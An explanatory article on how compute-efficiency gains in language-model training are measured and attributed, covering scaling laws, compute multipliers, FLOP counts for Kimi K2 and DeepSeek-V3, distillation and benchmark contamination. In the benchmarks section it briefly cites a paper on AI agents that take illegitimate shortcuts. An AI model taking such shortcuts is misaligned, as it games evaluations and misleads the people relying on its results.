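# Measuring compute-efficiency gains in frontier model training and attributing them to specific techniques

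## What a compute-efficiency gain is

A compute-efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance. If one training method reaches that level with ten units of computation and another reaches it with two, the gain is fivefold. Developers report such gains for new model designs, training algorithms and text datasets. The same figure can mean different things depending on who measured it and what baseline they used.

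The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, software runs an enormous body of text through the model in batches, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. This produces a base model. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes post-training as the stage that teaches a model to solve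 science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

### Loss, parameters and tokens

A base model is usually scored by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text the model did not see in training, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token before seeing it. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 4.6 if the probability was 1/100, and zero if the model was certain of it, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because better predictions allow the text to be stored in fewer bits.

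Two quantities set the cost of a pretraining run: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model trains on, D. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications, and a simple rule gives it approximately:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each training token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights. As *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, this takes about twice as many operations because the model has to compute how the loss responds to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. That adds four operations, for a total of six. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and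 colleagues, 2020), which left out the smaller number of operations used to compare tokens within a passage. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs. DeepMind's own figure is 5.76 × 10^23, so the rule's estimate is about an eighth too low.

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power of the compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the model size suits the budget: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that keeps model size and data apart:

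L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the results of real runs.

With a fixed budget, a larger model sees fewer tokens, so one penalty shrinks as the other grows. The best split follows from a little calculus: replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). In practice α and β come out close to each other, which makes both powers about one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore hardly changes with the budget. A run with this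 split is compute-optimal. Along the line of such runs both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the formula collapses into one with a single variable:

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ)

Here C0 is any reference budget, and the new constant A is the reducible loss at that budget. The scaling exponent γ equals αβ/(α+β).

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their fit by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. The gain came from dividing the same compute differently between parameters and data. It counts as a compute-efficiency gain even though it required no new architecture.

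The formula is fitted to data from past runs, so it is reliable only within a limited range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the predicted runs grew larger relative to the runs used for fitting.

### Two curves and the distance between them

Now take two recipes. A recipe is the whole set of choices behind a run: architecture, optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), data and settings. Plot loss against compute for each, with compute on a logarithmic axis so that equal distances mean equal factors. The better recipe gives a curve that lies further to the left. Choose a loss ℓ, draw a horizontal line at that height, and read off the compute at which it meets each curve. The ratio is the compute multiplier, also known as the compute-equivalent gain:

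M(ℓ) = C_old(ℓ) / C_new(ℓ)

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. A multiplier of 1.25 means the old recipe needs 1.25 times the compute of the new one, which is a saving of 20 percent. A "40 percent gain" could mean either a multiplier of 1.4 or a saving of 40 percent, which is a multiplier of 1.67.

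The vertical distance between the curves is easier to measure but hard to interpret, because the amount of compute needed to produce the same drop in loss depends on how steep the curve is. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes 22 percent more compute. For the same reason, an error of 1 percent in one of the two losses causes an error of about a fifth in the compute multiplier.

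Solving the scaling law for compute gives C(ℓ) = C0 × (A/(ℓ − E))^(1/γ). If the two recipes have the same E and the same γ, then M = (A_old/A_new)^(1/γ), which is the same at every loss, so one curve is a sideways shift of the other. If the exponents differ, the curves spread apart or cross, and a multiplier means little without the scale at which it was measured. Chen and colleagues observed both patterns. Making a standard model deeper and narrower gave a constant multiplier of about 1.08. A package of changes that included "model growth", which adds layers partway through training, gave 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.55 at 10^20.

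A run's effective compute is the amount of compute the baseline would have needed to do as well. It equals the run's training compute times its multiplier, and it is meaningful only if the baseline is named. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses the term in this sense. The largest run by Chen and colleagues used 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, and they estimated a multiplier of 1.8 at that scale from their fitted curves. Its effective compute was therefore about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOPs relative to a standard transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models use.

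### Why a better model is not enough

The same run shows how much a comparison between two finished models can mislead. It matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a set of benchmarks called CORE with roughly a twentieth of the compute. But against a standard transformer that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data, the compute advantage was a factor of 1.8 at equal loss and 2.5 to 3.5 at equal CORE scores. Most of the twentyfold gap therefore does not come from the new architecture. GPT-3 was trained on different data, and its CORE score is an estimate from a separate evaluation pipeline. Chen and colleagues call the twentyfold figure indicative rather than a controlled comparison.

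A new model can beat an old one simply because its developer used more compute, in which case the training recipe may be no better. Newer chips perform more operations per second or per dollar, which makes a training run faster or cheaper but doesn't change the number of operations. The cost of training can therefore fall tenfold while the compute multiplier stays at one.

Training on more tokens takes more compute, which the D in 6ND already accounts for. But if a cleaner corpus lets the same model reach the same performance with fewer tokens, that is an efficiency gain and should be attributed to the corpus. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, they attributed a factor of 12.0 to the data and 3.7 to the recipes. These runs are small and the benchmarks are noisy,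 but crediting the whole improvement to architecture and optimizers would have been badly wrong.

Post-training can improve a model with no change to its pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) found that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models are equally good, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent of the frontier's rate. So a good part of the progress that users notice does not show up in the pretraining loss.

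Capability is what a model can do. Compute efficiency is how little compute a training recipe needs to reach a fixed level of capability. The two need separate names because a recipe can be very efficient in runs too small to produce a useful model.

Overtraining causes a subtler confusion. The compute-optimal ratio in the Chinchilla work is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, which rises with its size, and so trains a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal. The resulting model performs well for its size but takes more compute to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss.

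The scaling law can be used to calculate how much extra compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. If α and β are both one third, the penalties for limited model size and limited data are equal at the optimum. Cutting the model to a third of its size raises the first penalty by 44 percent, so the second must fall by 44 percent to keep the loss the same. That takes 5.8 times as much data. The smaller model therefore needs 1.9 times the compute and trains on about 345 tokens per parameter instead of 20. A small new model can match a large old one whether training efficiency has risen, stayed the same or fallen.

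A comparison can also mislead when the baseline was trained on too few tokens for its size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so any comparison with it includes the benefit of correcting that imbalance. The best ratio also varies by design, so 20 tokens per parameter is not always right. Chen and colleagues fitted the ratio separately for each design and got 5 tokens per stored parameter for their standard transformer and 7 to 8 for the versions with growth. Using the same ratio for both designs would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

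### Who needs the number

Laboratories need to know the compute-efficiency gain from a change when they choose a training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can typically train its largest model only once, so it has to make its choices from smaller runs. Whether a change's multiplier holds up or shrinks as those runs get larger helps the developer decide whether to adopt it.

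Forecasters need to measure efficiency gains because compute and efficiency multiply. If the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, as the Epoch AI newsletter post argues (its writer's personal view, not the institute's), then a capability can arrive sooner than the growth of data centers would suggest, and laboratories with less hardware can follow soon after. The measurement also matters to the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress in software alone. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the answer depends partly on how companies measure their gains, since an innovation that helps only in very large runs does little for researchers whose supply of chips has stopped growing. Efficiency estimates are also needed to interpret training results. *Interpreting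 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5, which have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The losses alone don't show how much of that fall came from more efficient training and how much from more compute.

Efficiency gains matter to regulators because some rules apply only above a stated number of training FLOPs. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's capability when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, because pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of training compute and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Efficiency gains weaken such a threshold. Once training recipes are three times as efficient, a run just under the threshold has three times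 the effective compute it would have had when the rule was new.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this worry in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, some at the frontier among them, had used no more than 10^26 FLOPs. backslashN took this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. The correction is fair, but it does little for a rule meant to catch every frontier model.

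A compute-efficiency gain has to be measured, attributed to particular changes, and traced to whoever had each idea first. All three tasks apply to the multiplier of 1.55 that Chen and colleagues report at 10^20 FLOPs. They measured it against a standard transformer that they had tuned separately. The multiplier is the product of about 1.08 from the deeper shape, about 1.24 from an operation that normalizes the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier one, and about 1.16 from growth. They could calculate these separate contributions because they had trained the intermediate versions. A developer who changes twenty things at once and trains only the final model cannot work out how much each change contributed.

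It is less clear whether Chen and colleagues were first. They say that their method of growing the model by copying trained layers follows one that Du and colleagues published in 2024, and that public training projects such as nanochat were already feeding early signals back into later layers. Chen and colleagues can claim the finding that these changes improve the scaling exponent. Whether that makes them first depends on whether the credit is for the technique or for discovering its effect at scale.

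## Counting the training compute

Both halves of a compute multiplier are amounts of training compute, so an error in counting either of them goes straight into the result. When a developer publishes a model's size and data, the basic count takes one line. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, uses 31.7 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives

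6 × (31.7 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.95 × 10^24 FLOPs

The same figure appears in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), which compares the start-up's own training recipe with those of open models. The figure depends on several choices about what to count.

### Which parameters and which operations

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters, 33 times the number in the formula. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), each of these layers has 384 experts and uses eight of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N must count only the active parameters. The inactive parameters still take up memory. Moonshot needed about 6 terabytes to store the weights and their gradients,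 spread over each group of 256 chips.

Moonshot puts the active parameters at 32.6 billion. Magic's count is slightly lower because it leaves out the token embeddings, a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. This is reasonable because a lookup needs no multiplication. *KITE* (2026), a paper on enlarging trained models, also leaves out the output head, which turns the model's last internal state into a probability for every possible token. The head does require multiplication, and its share of the operations is larger in small models. With 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a standard transformer has about 300 million parameters in its layers and 100 million in its head, so a count without the head misses a quarter of the operations. In a model the size of Kimi K2, the head accounts for a few percent. Leaving it out understates the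 compute of small runs on a scaling ladder more than that of large ones, which distorts the fitted slope.

The rule leaves out attention, the comparisons between tokens. These comparisons use no weights of their own, and their number per token grows with the length of the passage. According to the Kimi K2 report, doubling the number of attention heads (parallel sets of comparisons) from 64 to 128 would raise the FLOPs of running the model on a 128,000-token passage by 83 percent. The work that grows with the number of heads must therefore already be about 83 percent of the total at that length. Moonshot did nearly all of the pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens, a thirty-second as long. Scaled down in proportion, the omitted comparisons come to roughly a tenth of the work done with the weights.

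| What the count includes | N | FLOPs for Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters without token embeddings | 31.7 billion | 2.95 × 10^24 |
| Active parameters as Moonshot reports them | 32.6 billion | 3.03 × 10^24 |
| First row plus a rough allowance for attention | 31.7 billion | about 3.2 × 10^24 |
| All parameters, active or not (an error) | 1.04 trillion | 9.7 × 10^25 |

A ratio of two 6ND counts is still fair if attention accounts for the same share of training compute in both models. If one developer trained on long sequences and the other on short ones, the ratio is biased in favor of the first. Magic used 6ND for every model because some developers do not publish their sequence lengths.

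### Operations, time and money

A FLOP count doesn't measure how fast the chips ran. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the FLOPs by the chip time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 is rated at about 990 trillion per second for 16-bit numbers, so the run's utilization, the share of the rated speed it achieved, was 33 percent. The rated speed for 8-bit numbers is twice as high, and measured against that, utilization was 17 percent.

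Two training runs with similar FLOP counts can take quite different amounts of chip time if they use different number precision, because an operation counts as one FLOP whether its numbers have 8 bits or 16. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits. The "significant compute savings" that *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) credits to this are savings in time and memory, not in the number of operations. Moonshot stored some intermediate values in 8 bits but kept the arithmetic at higher precision, because its preliminary tests had shown that 8-bit arithmetic risked making the model worse.

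The length of a run in days is an even poorer measure of compute. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which works out to 57 days, but twice as many chips could have done the same computation in about half the time. A dollar figure adds another unknown, the price of the chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated the cost of DeepSeek-V3 from its architecture and got 2.5 million chip-hours and $2.9 million. The chip-hours are within about a tenth of DeepSeek's figure, but the dollar cost is just over half of DeepSeek's, mostly because the estimate implies a price of $1.16 per chip-hour and DeepSeek assumed $2.

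Time and FLOPs can also move in opposite directions. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) makes attention faster even though the chip does more arithmetic. A standard program writes the full table of comparisons between tokens to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the next step. FlashAttention splits the table into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the processors, finishes each block there, and never stores the whole table. It recomputes the table when the backward pass needs it. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, while the traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The chip's main memory can deliver 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, so moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the processors are.

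The output is exactly the same, so the model learns just as much from each token. FlashAttention makes this step 5.7 times as fast but uses 13 percent more FLOPs by exact count. The 6ND estimate doesn't change because it ignores attention. The speedup for a whole run is smaller, since attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common implementations did, and BERT-large, an older model, 15 percent faster than the record. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, gives typical speedups of two to three times over standard attention code and notes that the arithmetic still grows with the square of the passage length.

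Approximate attention often has the reverse problem. Linformer, for example, replaces the full table with a much smaller one, so its arithmetic grows in proportion to the passage's length. But Dao and colleagues report that many such methods are no faster than standard attention, because they reduce operations but ignore the time spent moving data. FlashAttention was faster than all of them up to 512 tokens, despite doing the full computation. Linformer and some others were faster only beyond about 1,000 tokens.

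FLOPs are still the better unit for comparing recipes, but a developer also has to check how a new recipe changes utilization. If the recipe has a compute multiplier of 1.5 but lowers utilization from 40 to 30 percent, training to the same loss is only about 1.13 times as fast.

### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

DeepSeek's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a misunderstood training cost, although the company described it accurately. In its December 2024 paper, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. The hours covered pretraining (2.664 million), teaching the model to handle longer passages (119,000) and post-training (5,000). According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the $2 was a hypothetical rental price for chips in DeepSeek's own data center. DeepSeek also stated in the paper that the total excluded earlier research and ablation experiments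 on architectures, algorithms and data.

The first interpretations of DeepSeek-V3's training figures were mostly sound. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, wrote that it was now possible to train a "frontier-class model" for less than $6 million, and pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. That model used all its parameters for every token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its 6ND count is also 11 times that of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 therefore saved operations as well as chip-hours, at least compared with that one model.

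A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the figure reached a much wider public. Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* describes the story that spread, in which a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar American models for "mere millions". Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value on January 27, 2025. The story compared the price of one final run, at an assumed rental rate, with the entire budgets of American companies. It also applied that price to R1, although the figure excluded the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first objected that the cited numbers were "not yet true", then blamed the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the limits itself. In August 2025 *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* still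 compared DeepSeek's $5–6 million with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took the $6 million at face value but disputed what people compared it with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been three to four times cheaper. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by what he generously put at a factor of two in compute. Multiplying the two factors, he expected a model like V3 to be about eight times cheaper than the American models of a year before. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, and so "on-trend at best".

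He also distinguished the cost of the training run from DeepSeek's total spending. The company reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from that of an American laboratory.

The second argument is stronger because it needs only the distinction drawn in DeepSeek's paper, although the number of chips was unconfirmed. The trend argument depends on the fourfold annual rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. His team's published estimate, from 2020, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. The two rates also measure different things, because his guess was meant to cover better hardware and engineering as well as algorithms, so it describes a trend in dollars. Amodei was also a competitor, writing in an essay that argued for export controls. Still,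 he called DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive", and no plausible trend rate supports the claim that $6 million had bought what cost others billions.

### Compute outside the final run

Developers do many training runs before the final one. Magic lists three large runs, of 0.72, 3.85 and 1.91 × 10^24 FLOPs, before the one of 1.63 × 10^24 that it reports as its current best. Together, the earlier runs used about four times as much compute as that one. Magic also trained three small models for every change it considered, the largest using about a hundred times as much compute as the smallest. If the largest of the three takes a thousandth of the final run's compute, testing one change adds about 0.11 percent to that compute, and testing a hundred adds about 11 percent. Runs that crash or go wrong add more, and Amodei mentions large models that "needed more than one try to get right".

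Developers rarely publish these amounts, but company accounts indicate the scale. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure. No one outside the company can divide these sums among its models.

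Whether to include research compute depends on the question. A comparison of two recipes should count only the final run, because someone who copies a finished recipe does not have to repeat the experiments behind it. An estimate of how much compute a newcomer would need to develop the recipe unaided should include those experiments too.

The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to classify. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of its best text in different styles, and tested the effect on an early version of Kimi K2. Training for ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9 percent. Both methods use about the same amount of training text and therefore about the same 6ND, but the second also needed a model to write nine or ten times the original amount of text. Generating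 a token takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the rewriting model has as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating each new token adds about a third to the compute needed to train on it, and reading the original text adds about another third.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which may belong to someone else. Suppose the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and generates 1 percent of the student's training text. Generating that text adds only about 3 percent to the student's training compute. But if both models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, training the teacher took a hundred times as much compute as training the student. Including all of that compute raises the student's total about a hundredfold, while leaving it out treats knowledge from the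 teacher's training as an efficiency gain.

There is no agreed rule for whether to count a teacher model's training compute when a student trains on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question but leaves it open. For a developer who already has the teacher, or can rent it, the only extra compute is what it takes to generate the outputs. But if the claim is that a recipe reaches some capability from scratch with little compute, the teacher's training compute should be included. The safest course is to report the student's compute, the compute used to generate the outputs, and the teacher's identity separately. Amodei set aside reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, so his trend argument does not establish how much of V3's low cost came from distillation.

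### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that post-training used to take only about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. From around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration, GPT-4.5 might have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, while the new methods could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

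Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI was short of time, and it could scale up post-training faster on a smaller model. But the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

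Counting only pretraining compute would attribute the whole improvement in GPT-5 to a better pretraining recipe, when much of it came from post-training. The error would also grow each year. If the developer of the $22 million model in the illustration raised post-training spending tenfold, from $2 million to $20 million, the total would rise to $40 million while the pretraining figure stayed at $20 million.

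The compute counted has to cover the training stages that affect the performance measure. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a comparison at equal pretraining loss should exclude reinforcement learning compute on both sides. A comparison of finished models on a benchmark should include compute from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Even a developer's own figure can leave it unclear whether post-training is included. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10^26 FLOPs, but backslashN notes that it took a follow-up post to establish that this included post-training. The disclosure was unusual, since laboratories generally keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam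 McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Anyone who had used those estimates to calculate Anthropic's training efficiency would have underestimated it.

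## Choosing the measure of performance

The size of a compute multiplier depends on what counts as equal performance. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have nearly identical pretraining loss, but they are 22 points apart on a broad index of benchmark scores.

### Held-out loss

Researchers who compare pretraining recipes mostly use held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. This measure detects small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1/1,000 to 1/100, its loss on that token falls by 2.3, but a test that checks only the model's top answer shows no change.

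Loss also changes smoothly in cases where task scores jump. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time completes the task in about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per token, the success rate is 12 percent, and at 95 percent it is 36 percent.

Average loss can be measured precisely because every token provides a measurement. If per-token losses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the sampling error over 10 million tokens is about 0.001, or 0.05 percent of the loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that corresponds to an error of about 1 percent in compute. The true error is somewhat larger because neighboring tokens are not independent, but scoring the two models being compared on the same text cancels much of the error.

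### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text differently. One that produces longer tokens leaves the model with fewer predictions to make, each of them harder, so its loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. The usual repair is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

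bits per byte = (T/B) × L / ln 2

Bits per byte equals TL / (B ln 2), where T is the number of tokens, B the number of bytes and L the loss per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 per token, or 0.721 bits per byte. Another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4 per token, or 0.692 bits per byte. The second model predicts the passage better, with 4 percent fewer bits per byte, although its loss per token is 20 percent higher.

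This error can go unnoticed in a series of losses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Bits per byte puts two models in the same units, but a tokenizer can still make the text easier or harder to learn. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the claim, made in many papers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, because the result depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces per byte and how many bits the model needs to encode each token. If the tokenizer is part of the new recipe, the multiplier should include its effects on both learning and compute. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into 20 percent fewer tokens lowers D, and with it 6ND, by 20 percent. If the claim is about an architecture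 alone, both runs should use the same tokenizer.

### Text that resembles one recipe's data

Bits per byte doesn't allow a fair comparison when two recipes use different training data. A model is best at predicting text that resembles its training data, so a held-out slice of one recipe's corpus favors that recipe even if no document appears in both training and test. Mixed test sets have the same problem in a milder form. The test set in *Byte Language Models* contains 18,523 documents from sources such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers, which favors recipes that train on the same sources. A developer who removes advertisements and menus from the web pages used for training may even get a more capable model that scores worse, because it is worse at predicting raw web pages.

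Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of files from its own codebase. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, explains that OpenAI used such data for GPT-4.5 because public benchmarks leak into training text, whereas OpenAI deliberately excludes this code. The training text can still contain similar code, however. Critics of OpenAI's figures object that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code by more than their general improvement warrants.

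Ivanov tested that objection on open-weight models. He measured loss on three mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous text), each made up of three datasets written after every model's training data ended. Losses on the three mixes were strongly correlated, and switching between mixes barely changed his main result, though single datasets agreed less well. That is reassuring for a study of broad trends, but estimating a compute multiplier requires much closer agreement because small errors in loss become larger errors in the multiplier. The best available test for two recipes with different training data is to measure loss on several kinds of text that neither developer drew on, all newer than both corpora, and report each result separately.

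### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores reflect what users want from a model better than loss does, but they are less precise. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of two points may be due to chance.

Benchmarks also distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A multiplier measured near either end is meaningless because the score hardly changes with compute there. Guessing raises the low end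 to 25 percent on questions with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Developers often search the training data for strings of words from the test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take illegitimate shortcuts, cites evidence that paraphrased questions get past such a search. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared all 1,535 of the project's training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check would be much harder to run on trillions of tokens of web text.

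Information can also leak through repeated testing. A developer who tries a hundred changes against the same test and keeps those that score best has partly fitted the recipe to that test, even if the training data contain none of it. This applies to held-out loss too. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate test set and using it only once, for the final comparison.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) addresses a subtler problem. A developer may train a model on many multiple-choice exam questions, none of them from the test. This is legitimate and can make the model more useful, but it gives the model practice that an older baseline never had. The baseline would need far more compute to pick up the same skill by chance from general text, so the multiplier comes out too high. The paper corrects for this by fine-tuning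 every model on the same task data before testing it. If most of the gap then disappears, the new recipe's advantage was mainly practice at this kind of test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise and extends the range. The best-known combination is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI bases on the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that together these determine the score:

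score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the result for the ECI.

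The index is still noisy for individual models. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). Because these intervals largely overlap, the scores do not establish which model is better.

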